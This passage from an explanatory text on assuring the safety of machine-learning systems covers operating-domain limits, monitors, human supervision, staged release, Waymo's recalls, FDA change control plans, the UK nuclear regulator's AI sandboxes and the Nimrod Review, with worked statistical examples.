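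A more basic limit, which Littlewood and Strigini identified in a 1993 paper, is that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, not to the system in the real world. The description may leave out a dirty lens or a rounding error in the car's computer. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, so an assessor had little basis for deciding how far to trust a proof.

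Proof is still useful where engineers can state exactly what they want. They might prove that a small control network never outputs a steering angle beyond a safe limit, or that the ordinary code around a vision model always starts a controlled stop when the camera signal disappears. Neither proof would help the car at the roadworks. Even a detector with perfect pointwise robustness would keep reporting the old lines, because the error is in the requirements.

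## What to do when the evidence falls short

Testing the lane-keeping car against its target would take 300 million failure-free hours, so its developers cannot have that evidence before release. Many projects with less extreme targets reach the same point. They can then change the system, or the way people use it, so that safety depends less on whatever they could not show. Engineers have six main ways of doing this, listed here in the order in which a project should consider them:

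| Substitute | Missing evidence it replaces | New requirement it creates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operating domain | Performance in conditions the team has not tested enough | Keep the system out of those conditions and get it out safely if they arise | The system meets the conditions anyway |
| Add a monitor or a diverse second channel | How rarely the model fails | Catch a stated share of the model's failures in time to act | Both parts fail on the same cases, or false alarms make the system useless |
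| Keep a human in charge | Behaviour in situations nobody listed | The person must notice the problem and have time to respond | Attention lapses, or the person trusts the machine too much |
| Borrow practice from a similar field | Experience with this kind of system | A written comparison of the two fields | A difference that matters goes unnoticed |
| Release in stages | Behaviour in real use | Conditions for starting, finishing and stopping each stage | The first users are hurt, or the next stage differs from the last |
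| Decline to deploy | None, since the team accepts that the evidence is missing | Conditions for reconsidering | The harm that the system might have prevented continues |

The first option is to restrict how the system is used, because this removes dangerous situations instead of managing them. Staged release comes late, since it exposes people to a system whose behaviour nobody yet knows well.

### Narrowing the operating domain

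On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded, impassable stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car in this situation might slow down but not stop. Waymo made operational changes the same day. Its interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on its service and change its maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), which acknowledges the recall of 3,791 vehicles. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

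Limiting the weather in which a car may drive works quickly, and the benefit doesn't depend on how well the model recognises water. In an invented example, a car without weather limits meets deep water once in 100,000 hours. If the limits keep it away from 95 per cent of floods, it meets deep water once in two million hours. The limits don't help with floods that the weather doesn't cause, such as a burst water main on a dry day.

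The team also has to decide what the system should do if conditions change during operation. The office robot was effectively blind at 11 lux or less if its infrared camera failed, so its developer might allow it to run only when the lamps are on. If a power cut turns off the lamps during a delivery, stopping immediately avoids a collision but may leave the robot blocking a corridor that people need to evacuate. The robot therefore needs enough backup sensing to reach the wall. CBS News reports a similar problem in San Francisco, where Waymo's taxis shut down during a power cut.

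### Safety monitors and second channels

A safety monitor is a separate, usually simpler part that watches the ML component or its surroundings and forces a safe action. The 2021 templates by Bloomfield and colleagues divide the job among three guards, one each for the environment, the equipment's health and the system's behaviour. On the office robot, these could be a light sensor, a timer that checks whether camera images are still arriving, and a bumper switch that cuts the motor. All three are simple enough for the older standards to cover, so the developer can make stronger claims about them than about the detector.

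How much a monitor helps depends on which cases it misses. Suppose the slicer's camera misses one hand in 1,000, and a heat sensor at the feed opening misses one in 100. The chance that both miss a hand is

P(camera misses) × P(sensor misses, given that the camera has missed).

If the failures are independent, the camera and the sensor both miss 1/1,000 × 1/100 of hands, or one in 100,000. But a thick, wet, cold glove might hide both the shape of a hand and its warmth. If the sensor misses one in 10 of the hands that the camera misses, both miss 1/1,000 × 1/10 of hands, or one in 10,000, which is ten times as many even though each device's own miss rate is unchanged.

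The maker therefore has to test the sensor on hands that the camera misses. The sensor must catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10 of them, and 299 out of 299 to show that it misses fewer than one in 100. If the camera misses one hand in 1,000, collecting those cases would take about 29,000 or 299,000 hands. The maker can save time by searching for gloves and postures that defeat the camera, then presenting them to the sensor. The result is reliable only if the cases found this way are as hard for the sensor as those that arise in factories.

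The measured benefit of adding a second channel is much smaller than it would be if the channels failed independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran them on a million test inputs. Each program was very reliable, but more than one failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than they would have expected if failures were independent. Bloomfield and colleagues, in their notes on the TIGARS project, combine this with results from a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. They conclude that adding a second program makes failure 10 to 100 times rarer on average. If two programs each failed on one input in 10,000 and their failures were independent, adding the second would make failure 10,000 times rarer.

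Those experiments used ordinary programs. Work on character recognition in the 1990s found that carefully planning how networks are trained can make them fail on different inputs, but it gave little practical advice on how to do this. Fog can make two vision models fail at once, so a different kind of sensor seems a better choice for the second channel. But different sensors can share weaknesses, and a monitor may simply perform poorly.

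The TIGARS golf cart had a lidar monitor that was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot and override the controls. In laboratory tests, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle there or measured its distance badly. The testers moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it and continued testing. They later found from the lidar's log that the cart should have braked much earlier than it did. The tests do not give a failure rate, but they show why a team can't count a monitor as protection just because it is in the design.

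A system with two channels also needs a rule for disagreements, since it can't follow the majority as a system with three can. The golf cart had only two ways of measuring distance, so the team gave the lidar priority and used the stereo camera as a check. This works badly when the lidar is wrong and the camera is right. In a separate experiment with a model car, the TIGARS team used one network to decide whether the car was on a straight or a corner, and two others to steer, one for each case. This performed significantly better than a single network in early tests, but the first network sometimes chose the wrong steering network.

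False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. The golf cart sometimes braked for an object at a fixed, safe distance because its measurements varied from one frame to the next. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest braking only after several consecutive signals. If the cart takes ten measurements a second and waits for five signals instead of one, it brakes 0.4 seconds later. At 5 metres per second, that adds 2 metres to the stopping distance, so the cart has to detect obstacles from further away or drive more slowly.

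### Keeping a human in charge

Developers often rely on people for situations that neither the model nor its monitor can handle. People can understand a scene nobody planned for, but they are poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right.

In an experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on course while responding to events shown on a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, and the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases.

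If a supervisor caught 59 per cent of a model's misses, as those students did, a miss rate of one in 1,000 would fall only to about one in 2,400. The students were using a simulator and were not trained test drivers, so the figure should not be taken as an estimate for a car. But both groups' gauges showed the same events, so the difference between the groups is strong evidence that having an aid changed how carefully people watched. Uber's test operator in Tempe had a job similar to the students'.

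A team that relies on a human supervisor needs requirements for the supervisor's job. It has to find out how long a person takes to notice a problem and act, then make sure the system gives that much warning. The display should show the camera image or the gauges as well as the model's conclusion, because otherwise the supervisor cannot tell when the model is wrong. The team can also insert simulated faults at unpredictable times and count how many the supervisor catches, which provides evidence of how well the supervision works and may help keep people alert.

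Remote supervision adds a staffing problem. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars each need help once in 20 hours and each request takes three minutes. On average, two or three helpers are busy at a time, so a team of ten should easily cover normal demand. But if a power cut makes half the cars ask for help at once, those ten people need two and a half hours to deal with all 500, so the cars have to be able to wait safely without them.

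### Borrowing practice from another field

A project with little experience of its own may be able to learn from a field that has faced a similar problem. Bloomfield and colleagues observe in their 2021 templates that engineers working with new technology in aviation, space and nuclear power increasingly rely on goal-based rules and safety cases. A developer of delivery robots can adopt this approach fairly safely because it makes few assumptions about the machine.

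Borrowing a number from another system is riskier. Suppose a warehouse has run delivery robots at 1.5 metres per second for years without a serious injury, and the developer of the office robot proposes the same speed. The two robots may have the same weight and brakes, but warehouse workers are trained adults who expect robots, while the office has visitors and occasional children. The warehouse record is therefore some evidence about braking and very little about how people in the office will behave around the robot. The developer should write down the similarities and differences, and test whatever the differences affect.

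In the software experiments, using diverse programs made failures at least 10 times rarer. The gain from adding a second neural network may be smaller, because two networks trained on the same pictures share every gap in those pictures, as well as any misunderstanding that two teams of programmers may share. A developer can use a factor of 10 as a first guess in the design, but should measure the actual reduction in failures before relying on it in the safety case.

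### Releasing in stages

Some evidence comes only from real use, and a project can collect it gradually, starting where a failure would do the least harm. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest moving from simulation to test tracks and public roads as development proceeds. They say that going straight to public roads without reasonable assurance is not generally considered ethical.

Waymo expanded gradually within the San Francisco area. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes how the company began moving south from the city in August 2024, reached Mountain View in June 2025, and started offering freeway rides to the public that November. One of Waymo's engineering directors explained that higher speeds make freeway collisions more severe. Roadworks and police activity can also differ there. Millions of safe miles on city streets were therefore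 only partial evidence of safety on freeways.

For each stage, a team should decide in advance what allows it to start, what allows it to finish, and what stops it immediately. Here is a possible plan for the office robot:

| Stage | Conditions for starting | Conditions for finishing | Immediate stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff on one floor, in the evening | Laboratory tests complete; monitor tested on the detector's known misses | 3,000 encounters with people, all handled correctly | Any contact with a person, or any failure to give way |
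| Everyone on that floor, in working hours | Same software as before; staff consulted; attendant nearby | 30,000 encounters, all handled correctly | The same |
| The whole building | A check of every floor for glass doors, dim corners and other differences | None, as monitoring continues | The same |

If the encounters are independent, 3,000 without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. After 30,000 without a failure, the limit falls to one in 10,000. Setting the numbers beforehand prevents a team under pressure from ending a stage early because a week happened to go well, or deciding afterwards that a failure did not count. If the team changes the software, it should restart the count from zero unless it can show that the change doesn't affect how the robot behaves around people.

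Early users bear more risk than later ones, even if the robot never changes. Suppose the developer sees a 10 per cent chance that the robot has a hidden fault that makes it hit somebody in one encounter in 1,000, and a 90 per cent chance that it hits somebody in only one in 100,000. The first person to meet it faces an expected risk of

0.1 × 10⁻³ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

or about one in 9,000. A robot with the fault would probably have hit somebody within 3,000 encounters, so after that many without a failure the chance that it has the fault falls to about 0.6 per cent. The next person's expected risk is then about one in 64,000, seven times lower.

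The first users should be adults who know about the risk and are free to refuse. The developer should also reduce the possible harm by lowering the vehicle's speed. Consent is harder to obtain on a public road, where a new driverless taxi puts pedestrians at risk as well as the passengers who chose to ride in it.

### Declining to deploy

A team should leave the system out of service if, after considering restrictions, monitors and supervision, the team still cannot show that the risk is acceptable, or if the only remaining way to learn is to expose people to a danger they have not accepted. Leaving the system out may also be the best engineering choice. For example, the slicer's maker could replace the camera with a feed chute too long and narrow for a hand to reach the blade. Measuring the chute would then provide most of the safety evidence that the camera cannot.

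Declining to deploy a system is harder to justify when the existing situation is dangerous, as it is on the roads. The team should record which evidence was missing and what result would change the decision. Without that record, a temporary delay can become permanent for no good reason, or end because a customer gets impatient.

### Indicators, triggers and retraining limits

Once a system is in service, the team has to check whether its requirements were right. Injuries alone are a poor guide because they are rare and reveal a problem only after someone has been hurt. Teams therefore also track leading indicators, events that tend to precede harm, such as hard braking, requests for remote help or driving into a closed lane.

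Each indicator needs a threshold that triggers action. Suppose the office robot normally brakes hard for a person twice in 1,000 trips and makes 1,000 trips every ten days. If the team investigates whenever a batch of 1,000 trips has eight or more of these events, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 25 years. But if the true rate triples, the team will take 40 days on average to notice. With a threshold of six, it will take about 18 days, but there will be a false alarm roughly every 20 months. A single event that could easily have killed somebody should trigger an investigation, and the team should stop that kind of operation while it investigates.

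A serious event may also reveal that a requirement was missing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision after a Waymo taxi followed a police officer's directions and then briefly lost sight of the officer because something blocked the view. A sensible requirement is that an instruction to stop stays in force until the officer changes it, even if the car loses sight of the officer.

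Indicators still have to be tracked after a repair. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through field monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and later recalled the software. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

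Retraining a model can introduce errors even when its scores improve. The TIGARS team trained a network to distinguish normal computer traffic from attacks, then retrained it on twice as much data. On 170,603 test sessions, accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent. But of the new version's roughly 1,700 errors, 784 were on sessions that the old version had classified correctly.

Retraining a model can introduce errors that weaken a monitor's protection. For example, a camera model that used to compensate for a lidar's weakness with dark objects might lose that ability. The team should therefore compare the old and new versions case by case, set a limit on newly wrong answers in dangerous situations, and retest the model and monitor together.

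### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a procedure for agreeing such limits in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. National Law Review dates the final guidance to 18 August 2025, after an earlier version in December 2024.

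The plan describes the intended modifications, the protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes that most manufacturers' test protocols probably cover only performance, so they may have to add material on data and retraining from their development plans. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the procedure also includes triggers for retraining, a check that performance has not fallen where the manufacturer intended no change, and criteria for returning to the old version.

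Consider an invented device that marks possible bleeding on head scans. When the FDA cleared it, the software found 92 per cent of bleeds. Hospitals keep buying new scanners, whose images look slightly different, so the manufacturer writes this plan:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer commits to |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining on scans from new scanner models, with no change to the device's purpose |
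| Data | At least 2,000 scans from each new model, labelled by three specialists; test scans from hospitals that supplied no training scans |
| Retraining | Begins if the software finds fewer than 88 per cent of the last 200 confirmed bleeds on any scanner model |
| Performance evaluation | At least 92 per cent of bleeds found on the new scanners, with no loss on the old ones and no more false alarms |
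| Updates | Release to two hospitals first, with notice to users; return to the old version if either hospital's results fall below 88 per cent |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the change, including any bleeds that only the old version found |

When the share of bleeds found on one scanner falls to 86 per cent, the manufacturer retrains the model. The new version finds 94 per cent of bleeds on that scanner but raises more false alarms on an older one. It fails the evaluation, so the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, even if its average performance across scanners is good. A version for children's scans would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

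The procedure makes a manufacturer commit to limits before it knows the results, which addresses the worry that a team will fit its thresholds to its model. It does not determine whether 92 per cent is the right figure, and it works only if the manufacturer keeps measuring performance in hospitals. MedDeviceGuide, an industry website, quotes a 2026 review of radiology devices, which found that the public summaries of most devices with such plans mentioned no continuous monitoring or retraining triggers. Outsiders can't check whether the full plans include them.

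### Waymo's construction-zone recall

The earlier example of a lane detector failing at roadworks was invented, but Waymo's taxis have had trouble with real ones. On 11 April 2026, a taxi in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

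Entering a closed lane is a good leading indicator because it puts a fast car near road workers, whether or not it hits anybody. The events also came in groups, because every car has the same software and if one wrongly enters a closure, the next may too. A trigger that waits for several events in a month is too slow for a fleet that can produce seven in a day.

According to the recall report, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause is a gap in the requirements for the car's decisions. As in Tempe, better recognition alone would not have been enough, because the car might still have entered the closed lane to avoid another hazard even if a detector had reported every cone correctly.

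The version of the report that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy in general terms, as additional operating protocols and software improvements to keep cars out of construction zones and detect when a car is inside one. The 2 July version specifies better recognition of construction zones, higher priority for them over other hazards, and a lower speed whenever the car detects that it may be in one. It also mentions more remote assistance for a car that has entered a zone, which can shorten an error but not prevent it. A reviewer could turn each item into a test, but the report contains no numerical limits or test results. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways nine days later.

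The revision did not work well enough. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, and Waymo then suspended freeway service elsewhere. Its new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. By the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy beyond keeping them off freeways. In May, it had acted the day after the Bay Area events, but in the autumn it kept the cars on freeways through eight incidents over five weeks.

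None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. That record is evidence of safety for most road users, but it provides little evidence of safety for the few people who work behind traffic cones.

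The California ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, the company is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. If regulators required fewer than one wrong entry in 10,000 encounters with closed lanes, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. Fifty test cars that each met one closure a night would take 600 nights, or longer if several cars passing the same closure counted as one encounter.

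## Writing the safety case and having it judged

A developer that has to convince a regulator, as Waymo now does in California, needs a safety case that an outsider can check. Britain's civil nuclear industry is a useful example because its regulation is mostly goal-based and its safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has published its discussions with industry about several ML systems.

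### A safety case for one requirement

Inspectors X-ray the welds in a nuclear plant and look for pores, wormholes (long gas cavities) and places where the metal has not fused. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a proposal to let ML models read the X-ray films first. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station took part in the discussions. One model would pick out the films that show a defect, and another would decide whether each defect is acceptable or needs action. A qualified radiographer would review every film that the models flagged as showing an actionable defect, but only a sample of those they cleared. The developers would freeze the models after training. The target is the current industry standard of detecting at least 90 per cent of actionable defects, at 95 per cent confidence.

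A short safety case for that requirement might look like this (the test results are invented):

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The models detect at least 90 per cent of actionable defects in the plant's welds |
| Argument | Models with a lower detection rate would be unlikely to do this well on a fair sample of defects |
| Evidence | On films that the developers kept out of training, the models found 282 of 300 actionable defects |
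| Assumption | The 300 defects resemble those that the plant's welders will produce |
| Defeater | Most of the 300 are pores, which may be easier to find than unfused metal |
| Answer | Separate results for each type of defect, and a narrower claim if the models fail on one of them |

The statistics support the claim. Models that detect exactly 90 per cent of defects would find 282 or more out of 300 only about 1 per cent of the time. But the defeater concerns the assumption, so the team has to divide up the results:

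| Type of defect | In the test | Found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pores | 240 | 231 | 96 per cent |
| Wormholes | 30 | 30 | 100 per cent |
| Unfused metal | 30 | 21 | 70 per cent |

If half of the actionable defects at the plant were unfused metal and half were pores, the models would find only 83 per cent of them. The team therefore has to narrow the claim. Radiographers could keep reading every film from the welding processes that tend to leave unfused metal until the models pass a separate test on that defect. To pass, the models would have to find 29 out of 29 examples, or at least 45 out of 46.

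Those examples may be hard to collect. ONR notes that defects are scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so developers may need films from other industries or artificial images, which would make the assumption harder to defend. ONR also reports that the developers train and test the models only on images of defects. Such a test can measure how often the models miss defects but not how often they would flag a sound weld, so a model that flagged every film would pass.

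This small case would be part of a larger one. In both of ONR's projects on AI, the participants organised the safety case around three claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at first, and that it will still meet them in future. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* adds a fourth claim, also found in Adelard's 2021 templates, that a system which meets its requirements is acceptably safe. To support that claim for the weld models, the operator would have to show that finding 90 per cent of defects is enough.

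For the weld models, the claim about the future depends partly on the radiographer's sample. Suppose that 100 welds in every 10,000 have an actionable defect, the models miss 6 of these, and the radiographer rereads 5 per cent of the cleared films. Even if the radiographer recognises every defect, the chance of finding at least one of the six is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent.

If a change of X-ray equipment made the models miss 50 defects, the chance would rise to 92 per cent. The sample is therefore useful for detecting a serious decline in the models, but it is unlikely to catch an individual missed defect.

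### What a reviewer checks first

A reviewer should start with what the ML component may do and what happens when it is wrong, because the answers determine how much the test results matter. ONR and the Environment Agency report that participants in the pilot recommended a stricter version of this check, in which the operator should assume that the AI component will fail, and set its probability of failure to 1, wherever a failure could have significant consequences.

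Suppose one weld in 100 has an actionable defect, and a later pressure test finds 95 per cent of those that remain. If the models miss 10 per cent and the two checks fail independently, the share of welds that enter service with a defect is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000.

If the models miss everything, the share is one in 2,000. Under the pilot's approach, the operator has to show that this share is tolerable.

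This is a sensible way to find out how far the plant depends on the models, but it gives them no credit for the defects they do find. That would also make it hard for them to replace a human inspector, who does get credit. The pilot's participants thought no numerical claim could yet be made about an AI component. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of one. Yet the weld proposal has a numerical target. A number seems justified for a frozen model with a modest target if the test films resemble the plant's own. The regulators' caution is better suited to a robot that can fail in many ways nobody has listed.

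Next, the reviewer should ask whether the requirement is the right one, then test the assumptions, and only then study the scores. It also helps to trace a few test films from the original weld to the label and the model's answer.

No single specialist can do all of this. ONR emphasises combining knowledge of AI with a deep understanding of the application, both at the regulator and at the operator. For the weld models, the review needs a radiographer who knows which defects are hard to see, a welding engineer who knows which are dangerous, and someone who can examine how the developers trained and tested the models. A statistician should check the sample, and a human factors specialist should ask whether radiographers will still look carefully at films the computer has cleared.

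Operators that buy the system from a supplier still need some of these skills because they remain legally accountable for safety. ONR uses the term "intelligent customer" for an operator that can judge what it is buying, and says that the skills needed for this are currently limited in the nuclear sector. A supplier may also be unwilling to reveal its training data because they are commercially valuable, but the reviewer should treat withheld evidence as missing, whatever the reason.

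### What independence means

British nuclear practice requires an independent assessment as part of the safety case for a computer-based system. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, explains that such a case has two legs. Production excellence means showing that the developers worked well at every stage, usually by following accepted standards. Independent confidence-building measures are a separate, thorough assessment of whether the finished system is fit for purpose.

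Adelard expects ML to weaken both legs. ML lacks established practice and traceability, which undermines production excellence. Independent assessors often have to treat the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and checking its outputs. A model that succeeds on two similar inputs may still fail on one between them, so Adelard doubts that testing alone could give enough confidence.

The independent assessment is most valuable when the assessors bring their own evidence. For the weld models, they could collect films from another site and keep them from the developers until the test. Assessors who only reread the original 300 results would repeat any mistakes in the labels.

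Assessors also need to be free to reject the case. They should not report to the project's manager, help write the case they will judge, or earn more if the system enters service. This is hard to arrange in a field with few experts. An industry forum paid Adelard to help write the mock safety cases for the pilot, and Adelard later advised ONR on regulating AI. Nothing suggests that this biased its advice, but one firm's ideas can easily shape both a safety case and its assessment. To keep its own roles separate, ONR has a different team assess any real application that follows from its discussions with industry.

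### What the nuclear sandboxes tried and concluded

A regulatory sandbox, as ONR uses the term, is a series of workshops in which regulators and companies discuss a realistic proposal before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes the pilot as the world's first sandbox in nuclear regulation. Participants considered AI that helps decide which parts of a plant to inspect, and AI that controls or supervises robot arms in a glovebox, a sealed container for handling highly radioactive material.

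The glovebox discussion shows how an operator can make a safety case without proving much about the AI. One of the main dangers is a leak, which could happen if a robot arm hit the wall. The participants thought the key change needed to justify autonomous work was to replace the glovebox with a container that could withstand any force the arms might exert in a fault. Engineers can calculate a wall's strength using established methods, so the container's safety would no longer depend on predicting every movement the AI might choose.

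The pilot found "limited established relevant good practice" to use as a benchmark for regulating AI. The two proposals also raised very different questions. Participants concentrated on how to introduce the inspection system gradually and combine its advice with that of human experts, whereas their main concerns with the glovebox were the design of the whole system and handovers between the robot and its operator. ONR and the Environment Agency concluded that this favours a framework based on principles over one based on detailed rules. However, two proposals are a small sample, and some recommendations applied to both, such as introducing AI in phases and assuming that old training data are inadequate when a model moves to a new use.

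The second sandbox ran for seven months and covered nuclear waste as well as welds. One proposal was for a model to pick out particular items of waste, which people now do by hand. The manual process has sent no items to the wrong category, and the operators want to keep that record while working faster. The model currently detects only about 80 per cent of the items. A separate gamma detector would check the radioactivity of the items the model identifies, but this wouldn't reveal those it missed, so a reviewer would want to know what happens to the other 20 per cent.

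ONR reports no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but says that their safety will depend on the detailed design and that the findings are not a formal regulatory position. It also expects that, in the near term, each application will probably have to define its own framework of evidence. This supports the case-by-case approach for the kinds of system the participants examined. It is weaker evidence that the approach works, because nobody had to approve or reject a finished safety case, and the organisations that ran the sandbox also judged its success.

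The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) likewise doubt that agreed AI standards for nuclear use will arrive soon. In the meantime, they suggest starting from existing standards and looking for gaps. For example, if an AI system advises control room staff, the operator would apply the standards for control rooms and safety software, list the risks they don't cover, and find another way to control each one.

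### Grading scrutiny by autonomy and consequence

Regulators can't give every system the same attention. The three regulators' joint paper sorts AI systems by how independently they act and how much a failure could affect safety or security. A system may need more scrutiny if its failure could be serious, particularly when people would not have time to check its output before it takes effect.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) develops this into two sets of ratings. One depends on autonomy, and the other on consequence and on whether people or conventional monitors would notice a failure:

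| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Informs or advises people | Has limited control | Is fully autonomous |
| Effect of failures that are easy to detect | None or minor | Significant | No combination receives this rating |
| Effect of failures that are hard to detect | None | Minor | Significant |

Detectability is a useful addition because some failures are much harder to notice than others. Radiographers would notice at once if the weld models stopped producing answers, but a film that the models had wrongly cleared would look like any other cleared film. The models arguably have limited control, since they can clear films that no person will read, and this gives a medium autonomy rating. The consequence rating is high if a leak from the weld could significantly affect a safety function.

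Adelard gives no rule for combining the two ratings, and warns that they are not absolute levels of risk. A system that only gives advice could still be dangerous if it misled operators during a critical decision. The ratings also leave out how often the AI fails, because Adelard considers this hard to estimate.

Unlike the integrity levels in IEC 61508, these ratings don't come with a list of techniques or a target failure rate. Adelard argues against using discrete levels for the difficulty of assurance, because that difficulty depends on how well people can understand and test the particular model. A short decision tree and a large neural network might do the same job with the same consequences, yet need very different evidence. This is a good reason not to copy IEC 61508, but without set techniques or targets, two inspectors could agree on every rating and still ask for different evidence.

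Adelard also proposes an order for introducing AI. Operators would begin with systems that have little or no effect on safety, such as those that predict when equipment needs maintenance. They would move on to systems that conventional monitors can keep within safe limits, and then to systems that are harder to monitor but whose failures are tolerable, perhaps because the plant can shut down safely. Safety-critical uses would come last, with tight restrictions on the AI.

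### The developer's bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should look for ways it is unsafe instead.

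A regulator can build this into the review by having opponents write some of the defeaters. For the weld models, a separate team could search for films that fool them, and the developer would have to answer each result or narrow the claim. If both sides work without seeing each other's lists, the overlap gives a rough idea of what they have missed. Suppose the developer lists 20 defeaters and the opponents list 15, of which 10 are the same. A formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations gives the total number as

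20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

The two teams have found 25 different defeaters, so about five may remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss defeaters that are hard to think of. Even so, if the lists hardly overlap, the reviewer knows the search is far from complete.

### Unequal treatment and the cost of review

If every system has its own safety case, similar systems may face different demands. The regulators' joint paper allows for this between countries, since approval by one regulator does not oblige the others to agree. Such differences are harder to defend within a country. Templates, such as those Adelard published in 2021, reduce them by giving reviewers the same questions to ask, but two reviewers can still accept different answers.

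Published precedents would help more. A useful precedent has to include the requirement, the operating domain, the evidence, the unanswered defeaters and the reasons for the decision. Regulators should publish refusals too, because approvals alone don't show where the limit lies. They could also occasionally give the same case to two teams of assessors and compare the verdicts. Any disagreement would then come from the assessors, whereas some differences between verdicts on separate cases will be justified, because a model that reads films of thin steel pipes may not deserve the same treatment as one that reads films of thick pressure vessels.

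Reviews also take time and money. ONR was awarded £260,000 for the second sandbox, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*. The sandbox involved ten partner organisations and, as ONR (2026) announced in May, examined two applications. At the end, nobody had permission to use a system. ONR acknowledges that it needs dedicated funding for such work and that competitions for government money may not fit the industry's timetable.

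Preliminary discussions cost around £130,000 per application, which is small beside the benefits that nuclear companies hope for. ONR reports these as about £20 million for weld inspection on a typical new power station. A company that makes vegetable slicers could not spend anything like £130,000 on such discussions. Graded scrutiny would help such companies if a simple protective measure, such as a long, narrow feed chute, could qualify them for a shorter review. ONR is considering a lighter service that would look for fundamental problems early in a system's development. It is also considering having industry fund future sandboxes, which might save public money but would make the regulator's work partly dependent on the companies it regulates.

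### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's project team had produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct, and that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger.

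Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without properly checking it. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

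The failings of the Nimrod case could easily recur in ML. A developer might present a tidy diagram of claims while several defeaters remain unanswered, and point to a good average score as the Nimrod's supporters pointed to its years of service. Having an independent adviser didn't protect the Nimrod, because the adviser didn't do the job. A regulator should therefore ask for the list of open hazards and defeaters before reading the argument, and refuse any case that leaves a serious one unanswered. It should also require assessors to record which evidence they examined themselves.

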